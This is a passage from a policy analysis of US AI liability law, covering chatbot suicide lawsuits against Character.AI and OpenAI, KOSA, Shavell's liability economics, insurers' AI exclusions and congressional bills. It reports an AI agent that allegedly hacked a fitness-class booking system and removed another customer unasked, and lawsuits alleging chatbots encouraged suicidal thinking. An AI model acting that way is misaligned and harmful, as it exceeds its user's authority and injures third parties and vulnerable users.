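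In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Tran notes that she wrote that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as an alleged failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* reports that the claims against Google could also continue.

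Both sides of the debate have reason to read this ruling cautiously. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, says the court found that the chatbot's outputs are not protected speech. Conway said only that she was not ready to hold that they were speech at that stage. Tran writes that the court resolved the case cleanly as a design defect, but Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove a defect.

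Garcia never had to prove her case because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). ABC17 News counts Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas, and says the terms were not immediately available. The court dismissed her case but gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other judges can find Conway's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

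### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and drawn him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). They claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They also allege that OpenAI could already block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

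OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted by Rachel Metz of Bloomberg.

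The hundred referrals show why it is hard to replace a general duty with a list of features. If a statute had only required chatbots to refer users at risk to a crisis service, OpenAI might have complied many times over in a conversation that the parents say was helping their son to die. A jury applying a standard of reasonable care could ask whether the chatbot should have ended the conversation or alerted someone. OpenAI could reasonably answer that cutting off a suicidal teenager has its own dangers. A legislature would find it hard to decide in advance what a chatbot should do in every such conversation.

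After the suit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and alerts for parents when it thinks a teenager may be in distress. No statute specified those features at the time, so the case is some evidence that open-ended liability, or the publicity that comes with it, can lead companies to add the kind of safeguards the White House wants.

### The OpenAI cases in late 2026

On 3 February 2026, the California Superior Court put Raine in the same coordinated group as the Adams suit. One judge handles shared legal questions and the exchange of evidence, but each family keeps its own case. By 1 December, the group had grown from 12 cases to 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

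The plaintiffs mostly allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thoughts or worsened a user's mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Not all of them are parents of minors. Five of the eight early cases in the lawyers' breakdown, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), concerned deaths, of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

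One of the newest plaintiffs is Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Mathias had talked to ChatGPT about Stoic philosophy, and his father told KQED that these conversations led Mathias to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. Habib alleges in the suit that the chatbot did not end the conversation or alert emergency services when Mathias asked whether he should kill himself.

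OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families say that OpenAI's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects in a product. In a similar dispute in 2023, a Los Angeles judge hearing coordinated suits against social media companies ruled that their platforms were not products but let the plaintiffs continue with a negligence claim. If Schulman took the same view, the families could still win, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

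Other lawsuits concern medical advice to adults. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A 1991 precedent might help OpenAI. Two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia of mushrooms lost their case against its publisher because a federal appeals court held that product liability law did not cover the ideas in a book. The epilepsy case differs in that ChatGPT allegedly wrote the schedule for one patient, while every reader of the encyclopedia got the same text.

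States have also sued. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming, especially to parents, that its products were safe. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

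### How the clause would affect these suits

The clause on open-ended liability would not directly stop any of these suits, even if Congress followed it, because it concerns new federal requirements and the families rely mainly on existing state law. It also has little to do with adults such as the Florida pastor, unless Congress extends the same caution to all AI liability.

The third-party clause might not stop the suits over suicides either, because suicide is not a crime in California. The argument that Raine broke its terms of use would hardly help OpenAI, because people do not usually call a breach of contract "unlawful conduct".

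Congress could still weaken the families' cases indirectly by writing a detailed federal standard. In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no driver's airbag, and she sued Honda for negligent design. Federal rules at the time let manufacturers choose between airbags and other safety devices. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in 2000 that her suit conflicted with those rules, even though Congress had written that compliance with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from common-law liability. If Congress required AI companies to choose from a list of self-harm features, a developer could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for choosing the wrong one.

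### The duty of care in KOSA and the KIDS Act

Congress was already arguing over this problem in the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which Blackburn and Blumenthal first introduced in 2022. The Senate passed a version 91–3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. The text that the senators reintroduced in May 2025 would require online platforms, when creating design features, to use reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use and sexual exploitation.

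The House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, in mid-2026 without that duty of care. Axios reports that the duty remained a "fault line" in the debate later in the year. Supporters say it would make companies responsible for features, such as endless scrolling, that keep children online. Critics worry that platforms would hide lawful discussions of depression or sexuality because a regulator might blame a feature that recommended them.

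The two chambers also disagreed about state law. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said the KIDS Act's drafters intended to let states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care. Blumenthal wanted no preemption in the bill, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Courts would give more weight to the bill's wording than to Pallone's account of its purpose, so even a small ambiguity in the text could lead to years of litigation.

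KOSA's duty of care is less open-ended than it sounds. Under the 2025 text, only the FTC could enforce the duty, though a company could face fines from its first violation. State attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill, but families could not sue under it. The duty also applied only to reasonably foreseeable harms to which a design feature contributed.

### The June 2026 offer

In June 2026 Axios reported that the White House was negotiating with Blackburn over a package that would preempt some state AI laws. In return, the administration would support the Senate version of KOSA, age verification requirements and the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized AI replicas of people's voices and likenesses. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also lists a bill that would make app stores responsible for checking ages.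 Blackburn was running for governor of Tennessee at the time, and IAPP notes that a legislative victory would have helped her campaign.

As worded, the offer fits poorly with the clause on open-ended liability, because "reasonable care" is a general standard and the FTC and the courts would have to work out which design features met it. KOSA's list of mental health harms would also make it hard to judge a feature without considering the content it promotes, which raises the problem of ambiguous content standards again.

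The offer fits the clause's purpose somewhat better. The White House said it was worried about excessive litigation, and a duty that only the FTC can enforce would lead to far fewer lawsuits than one that any parent could bring to court. The concession might also have had little effect on AI developers. The 2025 text mainly covered social media, online games, messaging and video streaming, so it was doubtful that the duty would apply to a standalone chatbot. The administration could therefore have accepted a duty of care for platforms such as Instagram and still won relief from state laws for AI developers such as OpenAI.

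The trade had critics on several sides. *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected to tying preemption to separate bills. The James Madison Institute, a free-market group, called preemption on these terms a "Pyrrhic victory" because of the harm it saw to free speech. Children's safety groups disliked overriding state laws, and White House officials disagreed about how many to override, according to Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026). By late June the negotiations were proving difficult.

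Blackburn's office said the package would not preempt all laws on AI or child safety. For families like the Raines, it would matter most whether the preempted "laws" included the negligence and product liability rules that judges have developed. The Supreme Court considered similar wording in a 2002 case about a woman who fell from a motorboat and was killed by its propeller. Congress had barred states from having their own boat safety "law or regulation", but the justices unanimously held that her husband could still sue the engine's manufacturer. If Congress had barred state "requirements" instead, his case might well have ended there.

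## Do the recommendations shield developers from responsibility?

The White House's recommendations are easier to defend individually than together. The FDA knows more about medical devices than a new AI agency would, fifty sets of state rules would be a burden, and people should answer for their own crimes. The critics' strongest argument is that if Congress followed all the recommendations, there might be nobody outside an AI company who could make it act carefully.

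Suppose a developer plans to release a model without checking whether it can help criminals attack hospital computers. No federal agency has clear power to require the check, and under the recommendations, Congress would not create a new agency to do so. States could not require it either, because they could not regulate AI development. If a gang then used the model to shut down a hospital, the state could prosecute the gang but could not fine the developer for the gang's crime.

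If Congress also chose the broad reading of the third-party clause, injured patients could not win damages from the developer, though they still could under the narrow reading. The critics' case therefore depends partly on how Congress words that clause and partly on whether lawsuits by victims can substitute for a regulator.

### Checking the critics' claims

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, called the framework an "AI company wish list" on the day of its release. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) objected that the exceptions for consumer and child protection do not mention the privacy and AI laws that states have passed in response to new risks. The exceptions do omit these laws, and the omission matters more for AI laws, which are less likely than privacy laws to count as generally applicable.

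EPIC also criticized the advice that state laws should not "act contrary to the United States' national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". The White House did not explain what this would cover, and a developer could cite it against almost any state rule that delays a product.

Two of EPIC's other criticisms go too far. It said the framework does not mention AI's use of personal data, but the White House asked Congress to confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data for model training apply to AI. EPIC also said the advice on children focuses more on limiting companies' obligations, but only one of the seven recommendations in that part would do so. At least two would create new obligations, on age checks and safety features, though EPIC is right that these are vague.

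Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, called the framework "Mad Max for the AI industry" and said it would let companies launch harmful products "with no accountability". MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*, said the proposal would shield companies from liability under both state and federal law.

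ARI's claim about federal law does not match the document. The third-party clause restricts only states, and the White House did not ask Congress to repeal or narrow any existing federal liability. The closest support for the claim is the warning about open-ended liability, which concerns future child-safety duties. Sandboxes could suspend some federal rules, but the White House did not propose using them to suspend liability for injuries. ARI also acknowledged that generally applicable laws would still cover AI, which is hard to reconcile with "no accountability".

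Carson mainly objected that the White House would override state laws while discouraging new federal liability for harm to children. He exaggerated the extent of the override, since some state laws would stand, but the recommendations do combine the two. The White House also asked for a national standard and some protections for minors, but it did not propose any federal duty for developers to test their models before release.

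### The defenders' reply

The framework's defenders can answer that most legal protections for people would survive. A state could still sue a developer for lying about safety, and its general child-protection laws would still apply to AI. Congress and federal agencies would keep all their existing powers over developers. According to The Fulcrum, people who want to limit AI liability also argue that a single clear federal standard would serve ordinary people better than the current mix of state laws.

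Others defend the principle behind the third-party clause. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* criticizes a Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when customers use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers took reasonable steps to prevent it. It calls this approach "bad economics and bad law" and suggests that policymakers may simply be looking for wealthy defendants.

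The defenders are right that important laws would survive, but a developer that promised nothing and skipped a safety test might not break any fraud law.

The point about federal liability is weaker because so little federal liability exists. The main claims in the chatbot suits are negligence, product liability and wrongful death, which come from state law. Leaving federal liability alone would help most injured people only if Congress later created more of it.

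For these victims, it matters more whether state injury law counts as generally applicable. Negligence law is among the most general kinds of law, but the White House's exception refers to states' "police powers" to "enforce" generally applicable laws and does not mention private lawsuits. Congress would have to make clear that the exception covered those lawsuits.

Some supporters of limited liability would grant it only to developers that meet certain conditions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary system in which government-authorized private bodies would check whether a developer met a heightened standard of care. Developers that passed would be protected from injury lawsuits over customers' misuse. Ball, who later helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, would leave consumer protection and civil rights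 law in place. Read broadly, the third-party clause would give developers similar protection without requiring anything in return.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has itself treated immunity as a possible approach. Its *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three ways to deal with harm by AI agents: liability (the "stick"), immunity in exchange for outside audits and disclosure (the "carrot"), and a scheme that compensates victims quickly without deciding who was at fault (the "net").

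### Shavell's four factors

The economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School studied when the threat of lawsuits controls risk better than safety rules do. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984, identified four factors:

1. **Knowledge.** If companies understand a risk better than officials do, liability works better, because it leaves companies to choose the precautions.
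2. **Ability to pay.** If a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, it has too little reason to prevent the harm, and regulation works better.
3. **Likelihood of a lawsuit.** The same is true if victims may never sue.
4. **Administrative cost.** Courts and regulators both cost money, and the cheaper method has an advantage.

Shavell concluded that society broadly follows this logic. It leaves typical accidents mostly to lawsuits but directly regulates many serious hazards to health and the environment.

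A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the second and third factors into a formula. A company spends an amount *x* on care, and the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as it spends more. If an accident would cause harm *h*, the best choice for society is the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p(x)* × *h*

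The company faces a smaller sum. It cannot pay more than its assets, *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. It therefore minimizes:

*x* + *p(x)* × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. A company that might escape a lawsuit or could not pay in full spends too little on care.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs a developer $10 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $5 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected loss (the chance of the disaster multiplied by its size) falls from $100 million a year to $50 million. A company that would bear the whole loss takes the precaution, because spending $10 million reduces its expected loss by $50 million.

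Now suppose the company has just $500 million, so it would bear only a tenth of the loss. The precaution would cut its own expected loss from $10 million to $5 million. Since the precaution costs $10 million, the company skips it, even though society would have been $40 million a year better off with it.

A company with plenty of money would make the same choice if it expected to pay for only one disaster in ten. The two problems also multiply, so a company that could pay half of the loss and expected to pay in a fifth of cases would again expect to bear a tenth of the loss. In this example, the precaution is worthwhile for the company only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the loss.

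The example assumes that the company has to pay even if it was careful. Under negligence law, a careful company owes nothing, so taking the precaution would remove its whole expected payment of $10 million, and the poorer company would just break even. Negligence law can therefore give a stronger incentive, but only if a court recognizes that skipping the precaution was careless.

A rule requiring the precaution would apply regardless of the company's wealth or the chance of a lawsuit. But in Shavell's model, regulators cannot see each company's risk, so they set a single standard that is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous. He found that combining regulation with liability is often best. The rule sets a minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads riskier companies to do more. Liability alone is best only if companies can pay in full for the harm they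 cause and are always sued for it.

The model does not support weakening liability while also declining to regulate, but it leaves out some of the White House's concerns, including jury mistakes and useful products that companies might abandon. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) similarly warns that relying on liability alone can make companies too cautious when a technology is new and uncertain.

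### How the factors apply to frontier developers

The first factor favors liability because developers know how they trained and tested their models, while officials may know only what developers tell them. But this advantage is smaller than in most industries because, as Ball points out, even researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them.

Shavell's model also allows for risks that regulators understand better than companies do. A government could have this advantage if it tests several companies' models and has intelligence on foreign hackers. Companies may also be too optimistic. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists overconfident founders and a race for market share among the pressures that distort safety decisions in frontier AI.

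Developers vary widely in their ability to pay damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) calls people and firms "judgment proof" if they cannot fully pay what they legally owe. Google's parent company, which earns more than $100 billion a year in profit, could survive a $5 billion loss. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case. But a pandemic that began with a model's help could cost trillions of dollars, more than any developer could pay.

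The problem arises at much lower sums for small companies. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* calls it particularly acute in AI legal services, where many providers are young companies with little money.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot contributes to a death, the family may find the whole conversation on the victim's phone, but the victim of a hacker who used a model to write malicious code may never find out which model it was. According to Shavell, victims might not sue if the harm is hard to trace or if it affects many people only a little.

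The cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, though from a very small base, according to figures that Allen cites. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deployers barely appear. Copyright owners often have the money and evidence to sue, but victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack may lack both. The third-party clause would make developers even less likely to pay for such crimes.

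The fourth factor usually favors lawsuits. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explained that courts examine a company's behavior only after harm occurs, while inspectors have to check it whether or not anything goes wrong. Relying on lawsuits therefore saves a lot of money when the law governs millions of drivers, but much less when it governs a handful of frontier developers. The $5 billion disaster in the example would cost more than 300 times CAISI's current annual budget.

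Liability works well for harms such as false advertising and dangerous chatbot advice, where victims can identify the company and the company can usually pay. It is a poor substitute for regulating rare catastrophes. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also concludes that injury law needs regulation alongside it because it acts only after the harm. Even if the third-party clause is read narrowly, the recommendations would leave developers with too little reason to prevent the largest harms.

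### When an AI agent causes the harm

A man in Australia asked his AI agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. Axios reported in August 2026 that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer, although the man had not asked it to do anything illegal.

In a similar American case, the third-party clause's protection for the developer would depend on how the law treats the user. If a court regarded the agent as the user's tool, it might treat the hack as the user's unlawful conduct, and the developer could invoke the clause. The clause would not apply if the user had broken no law, because there would be no third-party wrongdoer. A state that made users responsible for everything their agents do could therefore unintentionally give developers more protection.

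Even without the clause, victims might not be able to sue anyone successfully. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, thinks an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

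Negligence law fills part of this gap because it does not require intent. A victim could argue that the developer should have restricted the agent's access to other computers or tested it more thoroughly. But a developer that took reasonable care would owe nothing. In many states, negligence law also generally does not compensate strangers for purely financial losses, which are all that many mistakes by agents would cause. California law bars developers from blaming an autonomous AI as a defense, but the victim still has to prove the case.

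Proving fault may be easier than the complexity of AI suggests. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts do not always need to understand how an AI system works internally. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer that something was wrong with it. That inference works when there is a clear rule, but it is less useful when an agent does something that nobody had thought to forbid.

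In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, even though Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the court's view that the summaries were "above all an expression of Google's business activities". If American courts also treated an agent's actions as the company's own, a victim would not need to find a human wrongdoer, and the developer would find it much harder to use the third-party clause.

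### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

An agent's behavior depends on the company that built the model, the business that deployed it and the person who gave it instructions. American courts have set few precedents for dividing responsibility among them. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) cites Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He says the law has not settled whether developers have a duty to keep their models from causing harm, or whether the users who give the instructions share the legal blame.

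An early Canadian ruling held a deployer responsible. In 2024 a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger CA$812 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Lior thinks frontier developers are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy their models may deserve a share if their own choices contributed to the harm. For example, a bank that gave an agent unlimited access to customers' accounts would make a developer's mistake much more expensive.

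Contracts often leave the cost with the customer instead. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to Allen, and other developers offer similar terms. A clinic that paid $60,000 a year for a model could recover at most $60,000 under such a contract, even if the model's error cost it $5 million. Several large developers promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, but not claims over deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks.

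An injured patient who never signed the contract could still sue the developer. But the caps weaken an important source of pressure on the developer, because the clinic is more likely than the patient to have the money and technical knowledge to sue. The third-party clause could weaken this pressure further if the clinic had also broken the law.

### What insurers now exclude

Insurance can make liability work better because it provides money for victims and gives insurers a reason to demand precautions. But many insurers are withdrawing coverage for AI. Allen reports that more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests to remove AI from existing kinds of cover.

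The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a claim just because the plaintiff alleged that it had used AI. In January 2026, a standard exclusion for generative AI became available for general liability policies, which cover injuries and damage to the public. AIG applied for an exclusion but has said it has no current plans to use it.

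Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are also spreading through policies for professional mistakes, and that most customers have not checked their cover. Until recently, many policies covered AI losses because they did not mention AI. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that insurers are now adding separate restrictions to cyber, technology, directors' and employment policies. A business could have all four policies without any of them fully covering an AI error.

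The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks across eight kinds of business insurance and marked about 80% of the combinations as excluded. That figure overstates the gap in coverage because it includes combinations nobody expects to be covered, such as a patient's injury under a policy for employment disputes. Some general liability and product liability policies still cover physical injuries from defective AI.

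Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough for a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which would pay for only 6% of the losses in the worked example. Insurers can cover house fires because most houses do not burn down at the same time, but a fault in a popular model could cause thousands of losses at once.

Allen finds it ironic that the government's light approach to regulation could end up restricting some uses of AI more than moderate rules would. Without accepted safety standards, insurers cannot tell which companies are careful. If insurers refuse to cover AI at all, businesses may treat that almost like a legal ban.

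Trout, whose employer works in AI insurance, proposes that Congress require major developers to insure against catastrophes. Ideally, they would buy coverage from a specialized insurer that they owned together. That insurer would have reason to inspect every member and would not have to lower its standards to compete with other insurers. Trout would not let a developer use an insurer it owned alone, because the developer would still be carrying its own risk. Any insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays, so the plan would work only if inspections and premiums more than made up for that.

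Nuclear power offers a precedent. Private insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor accident, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The law limits the industry's total liability, but plant operators must buy insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. They also need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal rulemaking body dedicated to their industry.

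## What have lawmakers proposed instead?

Proposals from members of Congress differ widely on who would oversee AI developers and when developers would be liable. Most would have federal law override some state rules, but in return would impose more federal oversight or liability than the White House recommended. None had become law by early December 2026.

The table compares six of the proposals. A discussion draft is a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill.

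| Proposal and sponsors | Date and status | Who would oversee developers? | When would developers be liable? | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (Lummis, Republican) | June 2025, introduced | No new body | Protected from claims over errors in professional use if they disclose enough about the model | Blocks those claims |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Democrat; Hawley, Republican) | September 2025, introduced | No new body; officials and victims could sue | For careless or defective design, poor warnings or broken promises | States could go further |
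| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act (Blackburn, Republican) | March 2026, discussion draft | The FTC and the Energy Department | For failing to prevent foreseeable harm, and for defective products | Overrides state rules on catastrophic risk |
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte, Republican; Trahan, Democrat) | June 2026, discussion draft | CAISI and private auditors it licenses | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking safety duties | Overrides laws on AI development for three years |
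| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | July 2026, in committee | A new Commerce Department official and licensed auditors | Similar fines, and up to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Overrides state rules on three frontier-safety subjects |
| Senate talks (Thune and Cruz, Republicans; Klobuchar, Democrat) | September 2026, under negotiation | The government could block models | For breaching a duty to design against catastrophic risks | Overrides state AI laws |

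### Reactions to the framework

House Republican leaders welcomed the framework on the day of its release and said they would work to turn it into law. Senate Republicans were less united, since Blackburn had published a draft two days earlier that would make it easier to sue developers. House Democrats led by Don Beyer of Virginia responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's December executive order on state AI laws.

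State lawmakers of both parties had opposed preemption long before the framework came out. In June 2025, 260 legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to reject the proposed ten-year moratorium. In early 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, sponsored a bill to make frontier developers publish safety plans. The White House opposed the bill.

States also kept legislating. By June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) listed Illinois, along with California and New York, as a state with a frontier safety law. The framework's advice on preemption matters more to state legislators than its advice on a federal regulator, because only preemption would take away their powers.

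### The AI LEAD Act: a federal claim for victims

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law. Under the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), a claimant would have to prove that one of four failures caused the harm:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
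- It made a specific promise about the system that turned out to be false.
- It sold or distributed the system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

The last ground is strict liability, under which the developer could be liable even if it had "exercised all possible care". But a claimant who blames the design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. In the earlier example of a gang using a model to shut down a hospital, an injured patient might point to a filter that other developers had already adopted. The patient would not need to show an alternative if the design was "manifestly unreasonable".

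The bill would settle a dispute in the current chatbot cases by treating every AI system as a product. OpenAI could no longer avoid strict liability in these federal suits by arguing that ChatGPT is a service. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before Congress passed it, if the claimant sued within four years of discovering the harm and its cause.

Under another provision, a developer could not enforce a term in its contract with a business customer if the term "unreasonably limits liability" for harm covered by the bill. The clinic in the earlier example could ask a court to disregard the $60,000 cap in its contract.

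Businesses that only use an AI system, known as deployers, would have some protection from liability. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It could also have to pay if the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, so businesses would have a reason to check who made their software.

The bill creates no rulemaking body, as the White House advised, but it rejects the framework's approach to liability. A developer could be liable for a dangerous defect even when someone misused the system, if the misuse was reasonably foreseeable. State attorneys general could also bring these federal claims, and states could pass stronger protections. Congress could technically enact both the bill and the third-party clause, because the clause limits only what states may do, but their purposes conflict.

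### The RISE Act: protection in return for disclosure

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming has proposed protecting developers from civil claims over errors their AI makes while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. If a radiologist relied on an AI system that missed a tumor, the patient could still sue the radiologist but usually not the developer.

To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the model and the main instructions that shape the model's behavior. It would also have to tell professionals about known weaknesses and update its documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. It could withhold trade secrets unrelated to safety. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

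American law already treats prescription drugs somewhat similarly. A drug company that properly warns doctors about a side effect generally does not have to warn each patient. But patients can often still sue over a defective drug, whereas Lummis's bill would also block many claims about an AI system's errors.

Like the framework, the RISE Act favors limiting liability, but it goes further by offering developers immunity from ordinary injury claims, which the framework's text does not ask for. It is also more demanding than the third-party clause, because developers would have to meet conditions to be protected. It would not protect OpenAI in the Raine case, because the user dealt with the chatbot directly rather than through a professional.

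The bargain's weakness is that disclosure does not make a product safe. A developer could accurately disclose a serious flaw and leave the doctor to deal with it. That may be reasonable if the doctor can check the system's answer against a scan, but it is much less reasonable if the system is useful because it finds patterns that doctors cannot see.

### Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

Despite its name, Blackburn's draft conflicts with much of what the Trump White House recommended. It would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would have the FTC write rules on minimum safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general and injured people could sue over defective products, much as they could under the AI LEAD Act. The draft would also repeal Section 230.

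Blackburn's draft relies on existing departments for oversight instead of creating a new agency. It includes the Department of Energy testing program that Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025. The program's mandatory tests for advanced models differ greatly from the industry-led standards that the White House favors.

The draft modifies the framework's approach to preemption. It would override state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but preserve generally applicable law, including judge-made injury law. For example, a state could not require a frontier developer to publish a plan for preventing bioweapons attacks, but a victim's family could still sue for negligence.

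Blackburn's position and the June offer to trade preemption for KOSA's duty of care both show that preemption and limited liability do not have to go together.

### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte of California and Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a much broader 269-page draft on 4 June that also covered workers, cybersecurity and research. Three Democrats and three Republicans backed it, including Obernolte and Trahan.

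The draft's safety rules would apply to developers of advanced models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. Private auditors would check each developer twice a year and send the results to CAISI, which would license the auditors.

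The bill would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, nearly seven times its current budget. CAISI's powers and the ban on state laws would both have ended three years after enactment. That time limit might have reassured opponents of a permanent regulator, but it would also have made experienced staff harder to recruit.

The draft largely followed the framework on state law by barring states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data among those the draft would displace. The draft departed partly from the framework's advice on industry standards, because companies would face fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking safety duties set by Congress.

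The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call quotes Brad Carson of ARI as saying the draft turned the floor for state AI law "into a federal ceiling". NetChoice, which represents technology companies, generally supported the effort but objected to "aggressive" audits and feared that data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets.

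The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal system for governing frontier models but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the sponsors moved in that direction the following month.

### The FRONTIER Act's new rulemaker

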